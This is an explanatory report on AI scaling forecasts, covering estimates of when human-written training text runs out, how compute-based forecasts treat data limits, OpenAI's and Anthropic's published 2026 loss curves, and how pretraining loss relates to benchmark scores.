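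### What to measure besides the curve

The most useful extra number is U, the amount of unique text available for the large run. If the run needs 10 trillion tokens and the developer has 2 trillion, the data will run out after one fifth of the training, and no curve fitting is needed to find that point. The Chinchilla formula has no place for this number, so Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose

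L = E + (L_0 − E) × h / (1 + h)

where L_0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and h is a sum of terms that grow when the model, the training or the supply of unique data is too small. The loss approaches L_0 when h is very large and E when h is close to zero. In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, the loss grows without limit as the dataset shrinks.

A developer who knows U can predict where the curve will bend, but not how much. To estimate that, the developer has to repeat data in small runs too. Suppose the plan is to train a model with 100 billion parameters for 16 epochs on 1 trillion unique tokens. The developer can train a model with 100 million parameters for 16 epochs on 1 billion unique tokens, which keeps the ratio of parameters to unique tokens the same. A second run of the same small model on 16 billion unique tokens shows what its loss would have been without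 repetition. Each small run uses about a millionth of the planned run's compute.

By Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula, with standard training settings, the small pair should differ by about 0.035, and so should the large run and its counterpart on fresh text. With four epochs the difference would be only about 0.007, which noise could easily hide, so it helps to repeat the data more often in the test than in the planned run. The developer also needs pairs at several scales, because in their more accurate formula the penalty also depends on the absolute size of the model and the dataset.

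An outside forecaster can rarely do any of this for a particular company, because the company's stock of text and its training methods are private. Outsiders can estimate how much text exists in total and how fast developers are using it up.

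## Forecasts that human text would run out, and how compute forecasts priced the risk

The best-known estimates of how much text exists come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. In 2022 its researchers forecast that developers would use up the high-quality text by about 2024. Two years later they moved the date to about 2028. The date depends on how much text there is, how much of it the largest dataset already uses, and how fast datasets grow. The amount of text is by far the least certain of these.

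### The 2022 count

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made separate estimates for high-quality text and for text of any kind. They called text high-quality if it had passed a filter for usefulness, such as peer review, editing or reader votes. They began with three kinds of text that are fairly easy to count.

| Kind of text | Basis of the count | Words |
|---|---|---|
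| Digitized books | 10 to 30 million e-books of 100,000 words, averaged with an estimate from yearly publishing | 0.62 to 1.8 trillion |
| Scientific papers | Up to 170 million papers of 6,000 words | 0.6 to 1 trillion |
| Public code | 21 to 65 terabytes on GitHub, about a quarter of it actual source code | 0.32 to 4.2 trillion |

They assumed that these sources would make up 30 to 50 percent of a high-quality dataset, as they roughly did in three training datasets of the time. Most of the rest was web text. Scaling up to the whole mixture gave about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The estimate for web text was therefore based on the proportions in existing datasets, not on the size of the web.

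They estimated the amount of text of any kind by combining five methods, whose central estimates ranged from 96 trillion words (based on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages) to 146,000 trillion (all digitally recorded speech). The combined estimate was 741 trillion, but the top of its 90 percent interval was a thousand times the bottom. They thought one rich company such as Google could very likely get 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's text messages, phone calls and video meetings.

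They also projected demand in two ways. One extrapolated the past growth of datasets, which had doubled every 15.8 months. The other started from a projection of training compute and assumed that data would grow with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues advise. The table gives the median date of exhaustion and the 90 percent interval.

| Stock | Past dataset growth | Projected compute |
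|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.6 to 2025.8) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Text of any kind | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

The forecast in the first row failed because the stock of text was much larger than Villalobos and colleagues had thought. Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later, or 12 and 29 trillion words at about 0.8 words per token. Llama 3's dataset exceeded the central estimate of the stock almost exactly on the forecast date, and Qwen3's exceeded the top of the range. Demand had also grown faster than forecast. The old trend would have taken datasets from 2 trillion words in October 2022 to only about 7.5 trillion by April 2025.

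### Why the date moved to 2028

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) attributes the revision to two findings from 2023. The first was that carefully filtered web text trains models at least as well as curated collections of books and papers. Because there is far more web text, this raised the estimate of the high-quality stock fivefold, from about 10 trillion tokens to about 50 trillion. The second was that repeating data for a few passes works almost as well as training on new data, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. These two changes alone give 100 to 250 trillion tokens. The published central estimate was 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This is the effective stock, already adjusted for quality and repetition.

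They gave an 80 percent chance that a training run would use the whole stock of human text between 2026 and 2032. If developers balance model size and data to get the lowest loss for their compute, the stock is enough for a run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which the forecasters expected in 2028. But developers often "overtrain", using a smaller model and more data than that balance calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. They estimated that Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was overtrained by a factor of 10. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would bring the date forward to 2027, and a factor of 100, which could be profitable under some assumptions about demand, would bring it forward to 2025.

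The new median fell more than two years after the end of the old 90 percent interval. The 2022 paper listed better methods of extracting good text from poor sources among the reasons it might be wrong. Its interval covered uncertainty about the inputs but left out that possibility, so it was much too narrow as a forecast of when text would run out. The 2024 interval allows for the two methods that had appeared by then but not for later ones, so it may also be too narrow.

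In October 2026, *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, still cited the 2026–2032 window. Others say the limit has already arrived. Yang Hongxia, a professor at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told a conference in September that no crawlable public data were left, according to *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (凤凰网, 2026). She has founded a company and promotes merging many specialised models as an alternative. In November, an expert panel convened by Stanford University concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). None of these accounts contains a new count of text.

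### The arithmetic of an exhaustion date

Suppose that the stock is S tokens, the largest dataset today has D tokens, and compute grows by a factor g each year. If data grow with the square root of compute, the number of years left is

t = ln(S/D) / ln(√g)

When compute grows 4.5-fold a year, datasets grow 2.12-fold. A stock of text 20 times the size of the largest dataset then lasts 4.0 years, and a stock ten times larger than that lasts 3.1 years longer. Forecasts that assume very different stocks can therefore give dates within a few years of each other.

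More recent estimates from Epoch AI show that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The chip supply is growing more slowly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute cannot outgrow the chip supply forever, because each new frontier run would take a larger share of it. Datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year over a longer period, faster than the square-root rule implies. The next table starts from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and uses the low, central and high estimates of the 2024 stock.

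| Assumption about growth | 100 trillion tokens | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5-fold a year, data with its square root | Mid-2026 | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, data with its square root | Mid-2027 | End of 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Datasets grow 3.7-fold a year | Early 2026 | End of 2026 | Late 2027 |

An estimate based on compute gives a similar result. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If compute grew fivefold each year from there, the largest run would reach 5 × 10^28 operations in mid-2028, enough to use up the stock of human text.

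The starting point is uncertain because Epoch AI's list also gives 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. That is close to the result of applying C ≈ 6ND to the model's training compute and the roughly 5 billion parameters it uses per token, so the entry may be a calculated number of tokens processed, including repeats. If the entry is right, one run has already used half of the central estimate, and at fivefold compute growth, runs would have reached the full estimate by mid-2026.

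The same formula covers overtraining. For a given amount of compute, overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the data needed by √k. If compute grows fivefold a year, overtraining by a factor of 5 brings exhaustion forward by one year, and a factor of 100 brings it forward by about 2.9 years, in line with the dates of 2027 and 2025 that Villalobos and colleagues gave. Epoch AI expected the web's text to grow by half by 2030, which would delay exhaustion by only about six months.

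### What a count of tokens misses

The 2024 revision depended on how useful web text was, which a token count doesn't measure. Common Crawl's archive holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, and one public research corpus extracted from it has 240 trillion tokens. A developer that trains on all of them gets a different loss curve from one that keeps the best tenth and repeats it ten times. A small model gains a lot from strict filtering because it has little capacity to spare, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality.

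Text in a particular language or field can also run short while the total stock looks ample. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If its share of tokens were similar, an indexed web of 500 trillion tokens would contain about 6.5 trillion tokens of Chinese, less than a fifth of Qwen3's dataset. 姚 writes that the public web has plenty of everyday and entertainment content but little specialist material from medicine, law or precision manufacturing.

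Villalobos and colleagues excluded private messages from their 2024 estimate because of legal obstacles and because competing companies each hold a part. Images and video can add to the stock of training data, and they counted one image, or one second of video, as about 30 tokens. That figure measures how much space an image or a second of video takes up in training, not how much it would lower the loss on text.

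### Progress in data that forecasters count as algorithms

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post, argues that the second term is misleading because much of this progress comes from better data. If so, a shortage of text could also slow a trend that seems unrelated to text. The post's author predicted that data would run out between 2028 and 2031 and that progress would then be slower than people expect, but later added that they had misread a paper's results on this question.

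An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate the two contributions. The researchers took one publicly known training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more heavily filtered. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and collection, using between 10^17 and 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

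At 10^19 operations, replacing the 2019 data collection with the 2025 one had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, a gain of about 1.51-fold a year. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much, or about 1.24-fold a year. Measured together, the two changes gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate results would give.

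It is unclear how much of this holds at the frontier. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Many improvements in recipes matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable, and experiments this small don't capture that benefit. Filtering probably helps small models more than large ones. The choice of test matters too. An earlier calculation for 2012 to 2023 estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold and attributed a factor of 6,930 to changes in models and training, which leaves a factor of only about 3 for data and everything else. But that calculation measured loss on a fixed text, and better data may show up more in benchmark scores.

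As a rough estimate of the effect on a forecast, if compute grows fivefold a year and other improvements, including better data, multiply that by 1.57, effective compute grows 7.9-fold a year. Without better data it grows 6.2-fold, and progress that would have taken ten years takes about 11.3. The collections in the experiment are mostly different selections from Common Crawl, and the gains from better selection must eventually run out because the archive is finite.

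### Synthetic text

Text written by AI models could in principle make the stock of training text unlimited. Among the experiments on repeated data, the best evidence for using such text is a run by Kim and colleagues, in which a model trained partly on text from an ensemble beat the estimated limit for direct training. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved capabilities only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. In those fields, developers can check many answers automatically and discard the wrong ones.

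Most other writing has no such check. 姚 warns of "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on data full of AI output accumulate errors and drift away from reality. The danger is greatest when each model learns only from the previous one's output, which a developer can avoid by keeping its human text. AI text already mixed into newly collected web pages is harder to avoid, so the newer text in the stock may be less useful for training, per token, than the older text.

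A forecaster can treat synthetic text as a multiplier on the stock of human text. If compute grows fivefold a year, a method that makes each human token as useful as five delays exhaustion by two years. Kim and colleagues achieved about a fivefold gain by combining several methods, but only on small datasets.

### How long a forecast slips once the text is gone

A developer that has used all the available text can still build larger models. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models can provide gains equivalent to up to about 100 times more compute before the gains level off. The Chinchilla formula gives a similar figure. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all the text would have 15 trillion parameters. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, limited model size adds about 0.013 to this model's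 loss and limited data adds about 0.011. Making the model larger can remove only the 0.013. If more text were available, the same improvement would take about 80 times more compute, with model size and data increased by the same factor.

The next table expresses this as a delay, assuming that compute keeps growing fivefold a year and methods stay the same. The first column shows how much more compute would have to grow, after the text runs out, to meet a forecast if the old trend held.

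| Growth still required | Time if data keep growing | Time with the data fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 50-fold | 2.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | Never |

Running out of text barely changes a forecast of something just beyond the point of exhaustion, but a forecast of something that needs a hundred times more compute fails. The exact cut-off is uncertain because 300 trillion tokens is 600 times more than any run used to fit the formula. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, larger models would be worth only about 10 times more compute instead of 80.

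### Data limits in forecasts built on compute

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated when it would become affordable to train a transformative AI system, and arrived at a median of about 2050. It compared the compute required with quantities from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. Data enter the calculation only by raising the compute required, since a larger model needs more training examples and each example takes compute to process. The date then depends on hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend, with no term for a supply of data that could run out. Much of the distribution for required compute lay many orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2020, where a fixed stock of data would matter. If text were the data required, the forecast date would be too early, and the formula could not be used to calculate by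 how much. Some of the report's scenarios would instead need long tasks in simulated environments, and the stock of text is no guide to the supply of those.

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* treats each of four constraints as a hard cap on the size of a training run in 2030, and takes the lowest cap as the overall limit.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, in operations |
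|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations will probably be possible by 2030 and that power will be the first constraint to limit their size. This conclusion relies on data other than text. The indexed web's 500 trillion tokens would support only 8 × 10^28 operations, and with compute growing fourfold a year, developers would reach that "data wall" about five years after the study, around 2029. That limit is 2.5 times lower than the 2030 projection, a gap of about eight months of growth. Images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data. Because the model grows along with the dataset, three times the data supports nine times the compute, which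 raises the cap to about 7 × 10^29 operations, above the 2030 projection. If the added tokens do little to improve the abilities being forecast, the lower cap applies.

A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again judged that growth in data could continue to 2030. It listed changes in investment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and changes in how AI is developed (such as automated research) as the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend, but did not include a shortage of text.

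The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, leaves the limit out less obviously. The model it released at the end of 2025 multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute", and relates that to the length of the tasks AI can complete. It has no separate quantity for the stock of text. A user who expects a shortage has to enter it as slower growth in software efficiency or a less favourable relation between effective compute and task length, so the size of the delay depends on the user's own assumption. A small reduction in growth postpones every milestone in proportion, whereas a fixed stock would barely delay the near ones and would make the distant ones unreachable.

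*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts both a text shortage and a slowdown in compute. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that matching the progress of the roughly six years since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Natural text would run out at about the same time, so later models would also lack the new text that earlier models had. Most of the predicted slowdown in progress comes from compute, and it would remain even if methods that learn from the same text improved.

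Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) also gave about a 20 percent chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The figure is the geometric mean of answers from a poll of some team members. It is much lower than the dates they projected for data running out would suggest on their own, because they expected a shortage to prompt better methods.

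To apply such a probability, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a data limit prevents the forecast event within the period, and that the timing is otherwise unchanged. The new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5 percent probability, since 0.5 divided by 0.8 is 0.625. If the old forecast gave 50 percent by 2035 and 62.5 percent by 2039, the median would move back four years. The median of a narrower forecast would move less.

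A prediction market could keep such a probability up to date, but only if its question can be settled. "Will AI run out of data?" is too vague, and a question about the largest training dataset depends on figures that the leading companies mostly keep secret. Epoch AI's list, for instance, has no dataset size for any of Anthropic's Claude models. A question about pretraining loss would be easier to settle, provided that developers publish the loss on a fixed text.

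## The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

In late 2024, journalists and researchers began saying that pretraining was no longer producing worthwhile gains. Outsiders could not check this, because the leading companies kept the losses of their large models secret. OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December, both to support the idea of limits on AI development. OpenAI's curve shows that loss barely moved for almost three years, then fell quickly in 2026. The cause is still disputed, because the curve does not show how much compute or data went into each model.

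### Reports of a wall in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Orion, a model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of expectations, partly because fresh high-quality text was hard to find. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. At a conference that December he said the world had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet, and that pretraining as people knew it would end.

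Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the November reports by posting "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that scaling would probably continue and that synthetic data could help with a shortage of text. Raschka maintained throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become boring compared with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and Altman warned users not to expect record benchmark scores. According to a write-up by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, the team that built the model saw data as a constraint and expected further progress to depend on learning more from limited new data.

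The debate mixed a claim about the supply of text with one about the results of large training runs. The loss could keep falling after the supply of text peaked, if developers filtered the text better or repeated it, and it could also stall while plenty of text was left. Published losses test the claim about results directly but provide little evidence about the supply of text.

### Thirteen OpenAI models on the same code

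OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, on a fixed sample of its own source code that it had kept out of the training data. The table shows several of the losses, along with the perplexity and the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct next token. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists most of the values. The GPT-4.5 value is approximate.

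| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | roughly 0.88 | 2.41 | 41% |
| Leading models of 2026 | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

All of these losses are far below the floor of 1.69 to 1.82 that researchers have estimated for web text. Code is much more repetitive than prose, so its floor is lower.

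Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines joined at a break to the data. The loss falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. The ratio is fairly uncertain, because the fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from about a dozen points. METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

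The slope of 0.022 also averages over an uneven period. It implies a fall in loss of about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, which came out only months apart. There was therefore almost no net progress in the three years after GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception in between.

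The late-2024 reports were therefore right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, at least on this measure, but a forecast that it would stay stalled would have been wrong. Raschka takes the data as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, which is true of 2026 but describes the previous three years poorly.

### Why only the shape of Anthropic's curve is comparable

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the break from the earlier trend is less clear than in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

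The levels of the two curves are not comparable, because the companies used different test text and split it into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models compress a file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. This difference of 0.23 comes entirely from tokenization, yet it is as large as OpenAI's entire improvement since GPT-3.5.

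The slopes are not comparable either, because splitting the text into more tokens shrinks every change in per-token loss by the same proportion. A forecaster can still check whether and when each curve bends.

### Data, scale and delayed research

The shape of Anthropic's curve is evidence against an industry-wide data limit. If usable text had run out for everyone around 2024, Anthropic's loss should have flattened too. Developers could also still find more text, since Qwen3's 2025 dataset was more than twice the size of Llama 3's.

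OpenAI could still have had a data shortage, since companies license different material and filter it differently. But GPT-4.5 lowered the loss somewhat, whereas a larger model gains almost nothing on a fixed-dataset plateau. An explanation based on data also has to account for what changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. New text, better filtering or a better way of repeating text could each have ended a shortage, but the loss curve doesn't show which, if any, did.

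A simpler explanation is that OpenAI trained few larger base models in this period. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was focusing on the later stages of training. Base models of similar size, trained in a similar way on similar amounts of data, will have similar losses, so a flat line through them does not show what a larger run would have achieved.

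gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, combines this explanation with a delay in applying research. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of computing power grew. It then solved the problems with its large runs and applied everything at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud appeared close to METR's break. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five to six months later by gw's estimate, which leaves enough time for another of the largest runs, since outsiders usually put these at three to four months.

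This account fits the dates better than the others, and gw argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. But much of the evidence is indirect. Brockman was promoting a new model, and the claim about two years of failed scaling comes from outside reporting, not OpenAI's training records. OpenAI also finished and released GPT-4.5, a large run, during those two years, even if the gain was disappointing.

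AI systems may also have sped up the research. METR assessed Anthropic's progress in October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that AI is already speeding up AI research far more than he had expected. This could well explain part of the later decline in loss, but it is a weaker explanation for the break itself, which came eight months before the period METR assessed. The break is also less clear at Anthropic, where METR has the most direct evidence of help from AI.

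The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up in 2026, its average pace since GPT-3.5, about 0.06 a year, is the better guide. If AI help has permanently raised the pace, METR's 0.156 a year is more relevant. Starting from 0.76 in late 2026, the loss a year later would be about 0.70 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. Another year of data would help considerably in telling the explanations apart, provided that OpenAI keeps measuring in the same way.

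### Tokenizers and the choice of test code

The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports this concern and doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

A small test set makes the losses noisy, but probably not noisy enough to produce the 2026 decline. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, a model's average loss over only 10,000 test tokens would have a standard error of 0.02. The loss fell by much more than that, about 0.15, between GPT-5.2 and the newer model at 0.76. All the models also predict the same tokens, so part of the error cancels in comparisons. Noise could matter more for the small differences between models in the flat stretch.

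Changes in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, are a more serious problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI switched to one of about 200,000 with GPT-4o in May 2024. A larger vocabulary tends to pack more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict, and OpenAI may not have corrected its chart for the switch. If the new tokenizer split the code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model with a loss of 0.91 per new token would compress the code as well as a model with a loss of 0.86 per old token. The chart would then understate progress by about two years at METR's earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

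The switch could therefore have made the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it cannot explain the decline in 2026. Another tokenizer change could explain the decline only if it went in the opposite direction and split the same code into about 20 percent more tokens.

The choice of test text could distort both parts of the curve. Raschka mentions that pretraining teams adjust the share of code in the training mix. A developer that raises this share will probably lower its loss on code, even if its models get no better at predicting other text. Also, if the test text includes recent code that uses new software libraries, older models will do worse on it simply because their training data ended earlier.

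Evidence from other measures is mixed. According to Techkoll, combined benchmark scores such as the ECI show no break at the same time. This gives Ord's concern some support, although those scores also depend on later training that the loss doesn't reflect. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared loss with capability for models that anyone can download and found much the same results for losses on code, web text and miscellaneous training data. Loss on code may therefore be a reasonable test, at least for those models.

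A company could remove the tokenizer problem by reporting loss per character instead of per token. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set for all the leading companies. They also warn that the measure could become hard to interpret if a company trained its models to predict several tokens at once or fill in masked ones, instead of predicting only the next token.

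### What the curve could have told a forecaster in mid-2025

Nobody outside OpenAI had these numbers in mid-2025. A forecaster with access to them would have seen a clear drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then hardly any change apart from GPT-4.5. Extending METR's early slope from GPT-4.5 would have led the forecaster to predict a loss of about 0.84 in November 2026, and 0.76 only in 2030. OpenAI had reached 0.76 by November 2026, so the forecast would have been almost four years too late.

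The horizontal axis of the chart is time, so a forecaster applying a scaling law would also have needed the compute behind each model. Outsiders commonly estimate that GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 each took very roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as the model before it. The Chinchilla formula, with its original constants and a balanced increase in parameters and data, implies that a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss, so each tenfold step should bring about 70 percent of the previous step's gain. The step to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, so the step to GPT-4.5 should have lowered it by about 0.056, but the actual gain was roughly 0.03.

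The same formula gives an estimate of the floor from this small gain. If 0.03 was 30 percent of the gap between GPT-4's loss and the floor, then the gap was 0.10 and the floor was at about 0.81. This estimate was too high, since OpenAI had models with losses below 0.80 by the end of 2026. In mid-2025, though, it would have looked like good quantitative evidence that pretraining was close to its limit.

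The estimate was fragile because it depended on a difference of a few hundredths. If the newer tokenizer split the code into 3 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4.5's loss per old token would be about 0.854 instead of 0.88. Its gain over GPT-4 would then be 0.056, exactly what the formula predicts, and there would be no case for a plateau.

A forecast based on the industry's compute would have erred in the opposite direction, by predicting too large a drop in loss. By the same formula, fivefold annual growth in compute should have removed about half of the reducible loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's loss barely changed, because the industry's total compute differs from the compute that one company puts into its base models. A forecaster would have needed figures for each run to account for this difference.

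The developers have those figures, and they can train small models with each new method to see whether a large run turned out as expected. Kaplan notes that developers can use loss this way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but his published charts, like OpenAI's, plot loss over time. Some outside commentators suspect that Anthropic's Claude Mythos used much more training compute than earlier Claude models. If so, part of the 2026 decline in Anthropic's loss came from a larger run rather than a better method, and the same loss plotted against compute might show no acceleration.

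### How close 0.76 is to the floor

Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's recent pace, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months. At the earlier pace, it would take roughly three to four years.

Both calculations assume a straight line, which cannot continue all the way to the floor. Pachocki admits that nobody knows where the floor is. According to KIberblick, he also warns that close to it, small improvements in loss would correspond to large jumps in what the models can do. A slower decline in loss would then not necessarily mean slower progress.

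The table shows that the results depend heavily on the floor. It again uses the Chinchilla formula's exponents, which come from web text, and assumes that training methods stay the same. The last column also assumes that compute grows fivefold a year.

| Assumed floor | Compute increase that would lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute increase from 0.76 to 0.69 | Time from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
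| 0 | 3-fold | 2-fold | 5 months |
| 0.50 | 19-fold | 8-fold | 15 months |
| 0.65 | 270-fold | 730-fold | 4 years |

If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, it would have increased about 370-fold between GPT-4 and November 2026. With a floor of 0.65, OpenAI's newest model is close to where the compute trend alone would put it, and the rapid progress of 2026 looks like catching up. With a floor of 0.50, OpenAI is still far behind that trend. The table does not account for better training methods, which would have reduced the compute OpenAI needed for the same decline, so even full compute figures would not be enough to work out the floor from these models.

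OpenAI could narrow the range by training a series of small models with one method and publishing their losses on the same code. A lot of uncertainty might still remain, because the estimated floor for web text changed by 0.13 when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla runs, and OpenAI's loss has improved by only 0.15 since GPT-4.

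## Benchmark scores when the loss stands still

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with about the same pretraining loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, were 125.8 and 152.0, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Most forecasters see scores but not losses, so they would have had no reason to suspect that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Scores can change while loss stays the same because they also depend on the wrong answers offered in a multiple-choice test, on training after pretraining, and on how long a model may work on each question.

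### From the loss on one answer to a mark

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced how a multiple-choice test turns a model's loss into a score. The loss on the correct answer to a question gives the probability of that answer among everything the model could write. The tester then keeps only the listed choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The choice with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, which scores 1 if correct and 0 if not.

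Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer to a two-choice question from 1 to 2 percent. The loss on that answer falls by 0.69, but whether the model gets the question right also depends on the probability it gives the wrong answer.

| | Correct choice | Wrong choice | Loss on correct choice | Correct choice after rescaling | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1% | 2% | 4.61 | 33% | 0 |
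| Larger model, wrong choice also doubles | 2% | 4% | 3.91 | 33% | 0 |
| Larger model, wrong choice hardly changes | 2% | 1.9% | 3.91 | 51% | 1 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between a model's result and its training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the result was the probability the model gave the correct answer among all possible text. That share fell to about 40 percent when they rescaled the probability to the listed choices, and marking the answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

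Earlier researchers had attributed sudden jumps in scores to all-or-nothing marking, which suggests giving partial credit instead. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, but it did not restore the link. Predicting a score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong choices too. Their correlations are for single questions, however, and averaging over a large benchmark cancels some of the noise.

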